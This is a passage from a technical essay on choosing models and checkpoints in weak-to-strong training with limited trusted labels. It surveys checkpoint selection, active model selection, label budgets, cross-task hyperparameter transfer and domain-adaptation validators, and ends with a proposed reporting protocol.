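For 20 candidates, a margin of 1.5 points and 95% confidence, n is about 14,900 labels. The candidate with the highest score is then at most 3 points worse than the best one. The number of candidates matters little, since two would need 9,700 labels and a hundred 18,400. n is this large mainly because the inequality allows for the most variable scores possible and doesn't account for the candidates answering the same questions. If the best of the 20 leads each of the others by 3 points and d is 0.15 for each pair, about 1,300 labels give a 95% chance of picking it, by the paired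 calculation.

### What a few hundred labels buy for checkpoints

Checkpoints from one training run may differ by a point or less, so the formula can call for thousands of labels. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured what smaller validation sets achieve. They finetuned language models with up to 14 billion parameters on correct answers, not weak labels, and saved 10 to 31 checkpoints per run. They then compared three selection rules with simply keeping the last checkpoint:

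- **Accuracy:** pick the checkpoint that answers the most validation questions correctly.
- **Loss:** pick the checkpoint that gives the reference solutions the highest probability.
- **Agreement:** find the most common answer to each question among the run's checkpoints, then pick the checkpoint that gives these answers most often. This rule needs no labels.

The table gives differences in percentage points of accuracy on separate test questions, with 95% intervals in parentheses. The larger validation sets had about 310 examples for math and 1,024 for commonsense questions.

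| Tasks | Rule | Larger validation set compared with 32 examples | Larger set compared with the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, 60 runs | Accuracy | +0.32 | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) |
| Math, 60 runs | Agreement | +0.29 | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) |
| Math, 60 runs | Loss | +0.05 | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |
| Commonsense, 12 runs | Accuracy | +0.87 | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| Commonsense, 12 runs | Agreement | +0.27 | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |
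| Commonsense, 12 runs | Loss | +0.42 | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

Selecting checkpoints by accuracy or agreement worked better with more examples, and both methods beat selecting by validation loss. Neither was clearly better than using the last checkpoint. A separate test with 1,024 grade-school math questions was also inconclusive.

Chang and colleagues also show that scoring a checkpoint on the same examples used to select it is misleading. They split each test set in half and picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half. That checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other.

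The last checkpoint was hard to beat here partly because the training labels were correct. In weak-to-strong training, accuracy can fall well below its peak as the student learns its supervisor's errors. A large drop is easier to detect, so a few hundred trusted labels may be more useful there. The agreement rule may do worse, because the most common answer will contain any error that most checkpoints have learned.

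### Labeling the examples in dispute

On a yes-or-no task, a label for a question that both candidates answer the same way can't change the difference between their scores. The share of disputed questions is d, which people can measure without any labels. If the first candidate is right on a share w of the disputed questions, then:

δ = d × (2w − 1)

With d = 0.15 and δ = 0.03, w is 0.6. A random sample of 660 questions would contain about 100 disputed ones, so labeling 100 disputed questions gives the same information as labeling all 660. The supervisor can also be one of the two candidates. Labels for the questions where it disagrees with a student show whether the student's corrections outnumber its new mistakes, and therefore whether the student is better than the supervisor.

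With many candidates, it is less obvious which disputes to settle. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, keep a running probability that each language model is the best, and next label the question with the lowest value of:

sum over all pairs of models j and k of P(j) × P(k) × similarity of their answers

Suppose two models each have a 45% chance of being best and a third has 10%, and similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones. The sum is 0.82 for a question where only the third model disagrees and about 0.5 for a question where only one of the two leading models disagrees, so the method labels the second question first. Each new label raises the probability of the models whose answers resemble it. Across 23 datasets, this method needed 15% to 82% fewer labels than the strongest alternative to find the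 best model reliably.

Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, also use the candidates' agreement before buying any labels. Their method for classifiers, CODA, works as follows:

1. Add up the candidates' probabilities for each example and take the class with the highest total as a provisional label.
2. Use these labels to estimate how often each candidate confuses one class with another.
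3. Calculate the probability that each candidate is the most accurate.
4. For each unlabeled example, calculate how much its label would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is best.
5. Have a person label the most informative example, update the estimates and return to step 3.

The expected reduction in step 4 is:

current uncertainty − sum over classes of P(class) × uncertainty if the label is that class

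Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks with 9 to 240 candidates each. On more than half of the tasks, it found a candidate within one point of the best using fewer than 25 labels, and on more than 80% it needed fewer than 100. Over the first 100 labels, it chose better than five other methods on 18 tasks, and it sometimes needed more than 70% fewer labels than the best earlier method.

In Kay and colleagues' tests, CODA also failed badly on CoLA, which asks whether English sentences are grammatical. After 50 labels, its chosen candidate was only 0.4 points worse than the best. After 100, it had switched to one that gave the same answer to every sentence and was 56 points worse. This happened because CODA took the classes to be more balanced than they were and the candidates were biased toward one class. A similar problem led to poor choices on CivilComments, a set of online comments to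 classify as toxic or not. Since many weak-to-strong tasks have only two classes, people should compare CODA's choice with the raw scores on the labeled examples.

If most students have copied the same errors, the provisional labels will also contain those errors because they come from the students' consensus. Students that copied the errors then start with an advantage that true labels have to overcome. No one seems to have tested active selection on such students. Active selection also chooses unusual examples on purpose, so the winning student's raw score on them doesn't estimate its accuracy. Reporting its PGR requires a separate random sample.

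### Buying labels during training

People can also use trusted labels during training. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) do this in *When Self-Belief Misleads* for self-rewarded training on math problems, in which a model learns from its own majority answers. They saw the same rise and collapse as He and colleagues. Training became stable when they used true answers to remove the problems with a wrong majority answer, so those wrong answers were the main cause of the collapse.

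Some labels change training more than others. The model writes eight solutions per problem, and the algorithm turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely. Wang and colleagues calculate the advantages of eight solutions twice, once with the majority answer and once with the true answer, then measure the distance between the two lists. If the majority answer is right, the distance is 0. If five solutions agree on a wrong answer, the distance is about 2.8 when none of the other three is correct and about 5.7, the maximum, when all three are. A label is therefore most useful on a problem the model usually gets wrong but sometimes gets right.

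Calculating this distance requires the true answer, so their method, CARE, predicts it from the labels bought so far. One small network estimates whether each majority answer is correct, and another estimates how many of the remaining solutions are. CARE keeps the most reliable majority answers, buys labels for the problems with the largest predicted distance and drops the rest. With labels for 20% of the problems, average accuracy on six math benchmarks was:

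| Model | Untrained | No true labels | 20% chosen at random | 20% chosen by CARE | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.9% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.7% | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Adding labels for a random 20% of the problems made almost no difference, because the model still learned from wrong majority answers on the other 80%. Training only on the labeled problems worked better, so removing bad labels mattered as well as adding good ones.

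These results don't show that the 20% label budget is enough. Wang and colleagues say they aim to maximize the accuracy of the best checkpoint, and finding that checkpoint takes true labels outside the budget. If the table reports the best checkpoint, that would also explain why self-rewarded training scores well above the untrained model despite its later collapse. Wang and colleagues also varied the share of majority answers they kept between models, using the values that had performed best.

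### Training on trusted labels or selecting with them

Choosing one of 20 candidates extracts at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of information from a trusted set, however large the set is. Training on the same labels can extract more, and Zhu and colleagues found that this often worked better than using them only for validation. But using all the trusted labels for training leaves none to evaluate the resulting model.

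Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a budget between weak and true labels, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student trained on weak labels first and then on true ones. Each stage had its own validation set for early stopping, and the labels in both sets counted toward the budget. If a true label costs 1 and a weak label 0.1, the best results on three language tasks were:

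| Budget | Accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only weak labels worked best with a very small budget, and only true labels with a large one. At budgets in between, a mixture did better than either kind alone. However, Mallen and Belrose report the mixture with the highest test accuracy at each budget, and a supervisor would have to choose the mixture without knowing the test accuracy.

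How best to divide the trusted labels also depends on the student. On a benchmark of exam questions, 256 or 1,024 true labels brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter Llama model knew, but did not reliably bring out what the 8-billion-parameter model knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten labels. If this trend continues, training on trusted labels will become more attractive as students become more capable.

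Cross-validation uses every trusted label for both training and scoring. With 200 labels split into five parts, people train each student on the weak labels and 160 trusted ones, score it on the other 40, and then retrain with the best setting on all 200. This takes five training runs per setting. Because it selects a setting rather than a particular trained model, it can't pick out a seed that happened to train well. The comparison is also still imprecise. With d = 0.15, the standard error of the difference between two settings is about 2.7 points, even if the five runs behave like a single model.

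If trusted labels arrive gradually, people can score the current candidates on each new batch before adding it to the training data. This tests the candidates only on labels they weren't trained on. The batches have to be random samples, though, so this conflicts with buying labels only for the most useful examples.

### Where trusted labels come from

All of this assumes that someone can provide correct labels for the task. When the task is beyond the supervisor, experts working slowly may still be able to label some examples, but their labels can be wrong too. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people with or studying for a PhD get up to 40% of some specialized physics problems wrong. If the errors are random, the earlier calculation implies that a yes-or-no task would need about 1.6 times as many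 labels when 10% of them are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are. If the experts make the same mistakes as the supervisor, no number of labels is enough.

Later events sometimes provide labels, as when a forecast comes true or a program fails. These labels can be reliable on questions that no expert could answer in advance. But they may arrive after people have to choose a model, and people see only the outcomes of actions they took.

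The cheapest trusted labels come from easier cases. Hase and colleagues tested whether training on such cases is enough, using this measure:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

Hase and colleagues compared models' accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, after training on hard ones, and with no training on either. Training on easy questions usually achieved 70% to 100% of the improvement that came from training on hard ones. These results covered science, math and trivia questions and models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Easy data was sometimes the better choice because hard data cost more or had more label errors. They also saw signs that performance may begin to fall when the training questions are much easier than the test questions.

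In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found much weaker transfer. They estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models, divided each of six benchmarks into ten levels, and finetuned models on one level at a time. Improvements were largest at neighboring levels and shrank as the gap grew, and some models ended up less accurate than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, models trained on the easiest level did well on nearby levels but quickly got worse from about the middle upward. A test on easy questions could therefore favor the finetuned model even when the original is better on hard ones.

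The two studies partly differ in what they call hard. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures such as school grade had little relationship to difficulty for models, so questions that are hard for people may include many that are easy for models. The training method may also matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on shorter planning tasks and tested them on longer ones. It reports gains on the harder tasks for every method except plain supervised finetuning, the usual method in weak-to-strong training.

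These experiments train on easy cases. Selecting on them carries the additional risk that a copier passes wherever its supervisor is right. Suppose the supervisor is right on 95% of easy yes-or-no questions and 60% of hard ones. One student gives the supervisor's answer 98% of the time, and another has learned the task independently:

| Student | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
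|---|---|---|
| Copies the supervisor | 93.2% | 59.6% |
| Has learned the task | 90% | 80% |

If the two students' mistakes are independent, it would take about 600 trusted labels on easy questions to put the copier two standard errors ahead, but only about 40 on hard questions to put the better student equally far ahead. So a few expensive labels on hard questions can be more useful than hundreds of cheap ones on easy questions. People who can't get labels on hard questions can still compare the students at several levels of difficulty within the range they can check. A student whose lead shrinks as the questions get harder is a risky choice for questions beyond that range.

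## Tuning on other tasks and reporting the result

People who have no trusted labels for a task usually have plenty for other tasks. Someone who can't check a model's answers to research questions may still have the correct answers to thousands of exam questions. In cross-task transfer, researchers use tasks with true labels to choose settings such as the learning rate. They then freeze those settings and train a student on the target task's weak labels. They use the target's true labels only once, to compute the final score.

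Tuning hyperparameters on other tasks counts as label-free selection, but the labels from those tasks still help. Perez and colleagues treat few-shot learning with tuning on other datasets as a separate setting, and they object to comparing such methods directly with methods that see only a few examples of one task.

### Leaving out one task at a time

Researchers can rehearse the transfer on tasks where they know the answers:

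1. For each task, train a student on weak labels with every setting under consideration.
2. Measure each student's accuracy on true labels.
3. Set one task aside and average each setting's accuracy over the other tasks.
4. Pick the setting with the highest average.
5. On the task set aside, subtract that setting's accuracy from the best accuracy. This is the selection gap.
6. Repeat with each of the other tasks set aside.

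The students have to train on weak labels in step 1, because a setting that works well with correct labels may let a student learn too many of its supervisor's errors. With invented accuracies for three tasks and three learning rates:

| Learning rate | Science questions | Film reviews | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68% | 86% | 71% |
| Medium | 78% | 90% | 70% |
| High | 79% | 91% | 66% |

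With the science questions set aside, the medium rate has the highest average on the other two tasks (80%). It scores 78% on the science questions, 1 point below the best. With the film reviews set aside, the medium rate again has the highest average, and it scores 1 point below the best on the reviews. With grammar set aside, the high rate has the highest average (85%), but it scores only 66% on grammar, 5 points below the best.

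The average selection gap is 2.3 points, compared with 2.7 for a setting picked at random. On grammar, the transferred setting does 3 points worse than the average random pick. For a fourth task without true labels, researchers would average over all three tasks and choose the medium rate.

Three tasks give only a rough estimate of the average gap. Its standard error is about 1.3 points, and more test questions per task would hardly reduce it, because most of the variation is between tasks.

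### What has to be similar

Transfer works if the target task responds to the settings in much the same way as the other tasks. That is more likely when the tasks have similar kinds of answers, amounts of data, label errors, and gaps between supervisor and student.

The gap between supervisor and student may be the hardest to match. People mostly have true labels for tasks they do well, but the target is a task they do badly. Burns and colleagues found that early stopping helped more when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, so tuning on tasks with small gaps could lead researchers to train too long on the target. They could use a weaker supervisor on the labeled tasks, but they would have to guess how weak to make it.

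A stopping point probably transfers worse than a learning rate. The network and the training algorithm largely determine which learning rates keep training stable, and both can stay the same across tasks. The best stopping point depends on how soon the student starts to learn the supervisor's errors, which differ between tasks. In the earlier linear example, where the student learned the errors at a speed of 0.05, stopping at time 10 gave an error of 0.039. If it had learned them at a speed of 0.5, stopping at the same time would have given 0.247, almost the supervisor's own error of 0.25.

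Researchers could transfer a stopping rule from other tasks instead of a fixed stopping time. They might compare weak-label validation with stopping after one epoch on several tasks with ground-truth labels, then use the better rule on the target. If weak-label validation is better, the stopping point could depend on the target's own weak labels.

*Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (2026) similarly ranks several label-free signals on a case with known answers and discards those that fail. One signal fails because it measures only whether a single model is stable, and a confidently biased model is also stable. The paper does not treat passing this test as proof that a signal will work elsewhere.

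### Evidence on transfer between tasks and model sizes

*PMO-Dock* (2026), a paper on designing molecules, directly measures how well hyperparameters transfer between tasks. It tunes each algorithm separately on each task, then tries each task's best hyperparameters on all the others. For three of the four algorithms, performance dropped more when the tuning and test tasks belonged to different categories. For the fourth, the category made little difference.

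*Tensor Programs V* (2022) scales a network's starting values and learning rates with its width so that the best settings stay roughly the same as the network grows. This makes it possible to tune a small network and copy the settings to a large one. In one test, the researchers copied two settings to a network 16 times as wide.

Those networks did not learn from a weaker model. A larger student may have the same best learning rate as a smaller one but start imitating its supervisor at a different time. The best weight for the confidence loss may also change with size, since Burns and colleagues used a higher maximum weight for their largest models.

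For weak-to-strong training, the evidence on whether hyperparameters transfer between tasks is indirect. Burns and colleagues held out about half of their language tasks while tuning, and Anthropic's automated study applied two methods used on chat to math and coding but allowed changes to hyperparameters. Neither reported how much accuracy a setting tuned on one task loses on another. No one seems to have published a comparison like the one in *PMO-Dock* for weak-to-strong students.

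### Selection as part of the method

Researchers in domain generalization faced this problem earlier. They train a model on several labeled sources, called domains, and need it to work on a new domain whose data it has not seen. For example, the model might learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons and then have to classify sketches.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that an algorithm without a way to choose its hyperparameters is "incomplete". Choosing them requires assumptions about the new domain, just as training does. To compare the options, they built DomainBed, a testbed with nine algorithms, seven image datasets and three selection rules:

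- **Training-domain validation** picks the model with the best accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains. It assumes that the new domain resembles them.
- **Leave-one-domain-out** trains on all but one training domain, scores the model on that one, and repeats this for each domain. It picks the setting with the best average and retrains on all of them.
- **Oracle selection** uses labels from the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited it to 20 settings per algorithm and the last checkpoint of each run.

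The table compares plain training with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which trains a model to use features that predict the label the same way in every domain. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits whose color also predicts the label, but differently in each domain.

| Selection rule | Plain training, seven datasets | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
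| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

On Colored MNIST, IRM beat plain training by 11.7 points with oracle selection but fell slightly behind it with training-domain validation. On average across all seven datasets, no algorithm beat plain training by more than a point under any of the three selection rules.

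Leave-one-domain-out trails training-domain validation by 3.2 points on average, but about 2.5 of those points come from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, the average difference is 0.8 points. Colored MNIST has only two training domains, so leaving one out also removes much of the training data. *OoD-Bench* (2021) avoids the rule for this reason and because it requires many more training runs. The weak-to-strong version above has neither problem, since each student trains on a single task, but the settings it chooses can still be wrong if the target task responds to them differently from the other tasks.

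### Later replies in domain generalization

*One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) still follows DomainBed's procedure, including training-domain validation. *Moment Alignment* (2025) argues instead that selecting on the new domain is more realistic, because people are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from that domain. In weak-to-strong training, such data would be a trusted set, and competing methods should be allowed to use it too.

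True labels can influence the choice of hyperparameters even when the selection procedure is fixed. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers may have used test results to decide which range of hyperparameters to search. It recommends testing each trained model on several new domains. When a single model was selected using true labels from three test domains instead of one, its advantage over a model selected on training domains shrank by 35% to 79%, because one choice can't fit the peculiarities of three domains as closely as a separate choice for each.

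A rule developed on one dataset can only be tested properly on others. In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the checkpoints whose accuracy on the training domains is within half a point of the best, then pick the one that gives the most reliable probabilities. They developed this rule on one dataset and then applied it to 360 training runs on two others.

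Average accuracy on the new domains rose by 0.21 points compared with choosing by accuracy alone, but the 95% interval ran from −0.06 to +0.50, so there may be no real gain. Liu and colleagues say they had not fixed the formula for combining their two reliability measures before these tests, and they call that comparison exploratory.

They also show that a reasonable-looking score can fail badly when used alone. On one dataset, choosing checkpoints only by how well confidence matched accuracy led to the model from before training being picked in about 95% of runs. Its accuracy on new domains was about 2%. Limiting the choice to checkpoints with good accuracy on the training domains prevented this.

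### Label-free validators in domain adaptation

Domain adaptation, unlike domain generalization, lets the model learn from unlabeled target examples. Researchers in the field call a score for choosing models a validator. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, compared what papers said about validation with what their code did. Of 35 official code repositories, 30 used full oracle selection, which chooses models by their score on target labels. Six of the papers said they used one of three validators that need no target labels, but the code for five of those papers used the oracle.

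They then retested the algorithms with a thorough hyperparameter search for each, still using oracle selection. Papers from 2021 had reported that the best new algorithms beat DANN, an older method, by as much as 15.7 points on one dataset and 20.3 on another. In the new tests, the largest advantages were 5.6 and 7.9 points. On most tasks, switching from the oracle to a label-free validator reduced accuracy by more than the advantage over DANN. Two of the validators sometimes chose models that did no better than guessing.

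A larger comparison, *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022), covered a million checkpoints from ten adaptation algorithms. The validator that ranked each algorithm's checkpoints best selected models that were, on average, 1.7 to 6.3 points less accurate than those the oracle selected. The gap could be larger on a new task, because Musgrave and colleagues used true labels to identify the best validator for each algorithm. For six of the ten algorithms, the best validator was accuracy on the labeled source data.

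They also found that a high rank correlation can be misleading. A validator could order almost every checkpoint correctly but give its highest score to a useless one, which the user would then select. They therefore gave more weight to the checkpoints with the highest scores or accuracies.

Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, tested 15 validators on 21 pairs of source and target data. The best on average was V-measure, which scores how well the classes form separate clusters. Averaged over six adaptation algorithms, the accuracies were:

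| Model | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|
| Not adapted | 63.5% |
| Selected by accuracy on the source | 65.6% |
| Selected by V-measure | 66.3% |
| Selected by the oracle | 69.9% |

V-measure closed about 44% of the gap between the unadapted model and the oracle, and about 70% with the most favorable algorithm. Scoring on unlabeled examples held out of training generally worked better than scoring on the training examples, although earlier studies often had not separated the two.

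Validators can also fail to detect that adaptation has made a model worse. In one experiment where models adapted to each small batch of test images, Ericsson and colleagues included the unadapted model, which had 57% accuracy, among the candidates. For one adaptation method, every validator chose a model with less than 36% accuracy. In weak-to-strong training, a validator could similarly choose a student that is worse than its supervisor.

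In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) repeatedly divide the data into training and test parts, choose hyperparameters within the training part without target labels, and score the result on the test part. They also report results from selecting with target labels, to show how much accuracy is lost without them.

Recent papers still differ in whether they use labels to select models. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) selects its own models without labels in one comparison, while the competing models were selected on target labels. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) uses a labeled validation set and cites a study in which researchers labeled 300 target examples for this purpose.

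### A reporting protocol

Weak-to-strong researchers can adopt several of these practices directly. Others follow from the evidence but are not yet standard.

**Weak-to-strong papers should report every use of true labels.** *Tune it the Right Way* (2021) advises researchers to describe their tuning method and search space, and to publish the tuning code. Mismatches between papers and code in domain adaptation show that a general statement such as "we used no target labels" is not enough. A weak-to-strong paper should also report which labels trained the supervisor and the ceiling model, which tasks were used for tuning, and whether anyone used true labels to balance classes or choose a probe's sign. These additions are an inference from how labels have entered earlier experiments.

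Researchers should write down the candidate settings, seeds and checkpoints before they see any scores on the target. If they drop bad candidates after seeing the results, even a random choice among the rest can look good. Fixed search ranges and equal numbers of trials are standard in DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also repeated their entire study three times with new random settings, to check whether an algorithm had won only because its search was lucky. If researchers change the candidates later, they can label the affected results as exploratory.

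A report should give the scores of four candidates together: the selected candidate, the last checkpoint, a typical random candidate and the oracle's choice. If these score 78%, 74%, 75% and 80% respectively, the selection rule gains 4 points over training to the end and 3 over a random choice. Its selection gap, the distance to the oracle's choice, is 2 points. It captures 3 of the 5 points available above a random choice, or 60%.

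Parts of this comparison have precedents. Perez and colleagues report the worst, average, selected and best prompts, and the medical-image benchmark reports the best, last and validated checkpoints. The suggestion to report all four for weak-to-strong students is an inference from these examples. Researchers should also report the supervisor's accuracy, since using the supervisor's own answers may be the safest option. To keep luck from inflating the oracle's result, they can choose its candidate on half of the test questions and score it on the other half.

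**The baselines and the ceiling model should be tuned under stated rules.** A badly tuned ceiling model makes PGR too high. In the first PGR example, the ceiling was 90% and PGR was 0.55. If a poor learning rate had held the ceiling model to 86%, PGR would have been 0.69 without any improvement in the student.

Careful comparisons have an established practice of tuning competing methods equally, which can affect the results, as when advantages over DANN shrank after retuning. The recommendation to state the same rules for the supervisor and the ceiling is inferred from the PGR formula. The ceiling may use true validation labels because it represents training with correct answers, but choosing it by its test score would inflate its accuracy through luck and make PGR too low.

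Testing a method on whole tasks kept unseen until the end can show whether it works only on the tasks used to tune it. New questions from a familiar task can't show this, though they can reveal whether an earlier result depended on luck with particular test questions. Researchers in domain generalization routinely test models on domains they weren't trained on, but often reuse the same benchmarks for years. In weak-to-strong training, Burns and colleagues' held-out language tasks are a partial precedent. Keeping such tasks unseen throughout development, and reporting their results separately from those on the tuning tasks, would be stricter than current practice.

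Testing on several unseen tasks is better than testing on one, and researchers should report the results for all of them, including those where the student does worse than its supervisor. If they change the method after seeing these results, the tasks become tuning tasks, and they need other unseen tasks for the new version's final test.
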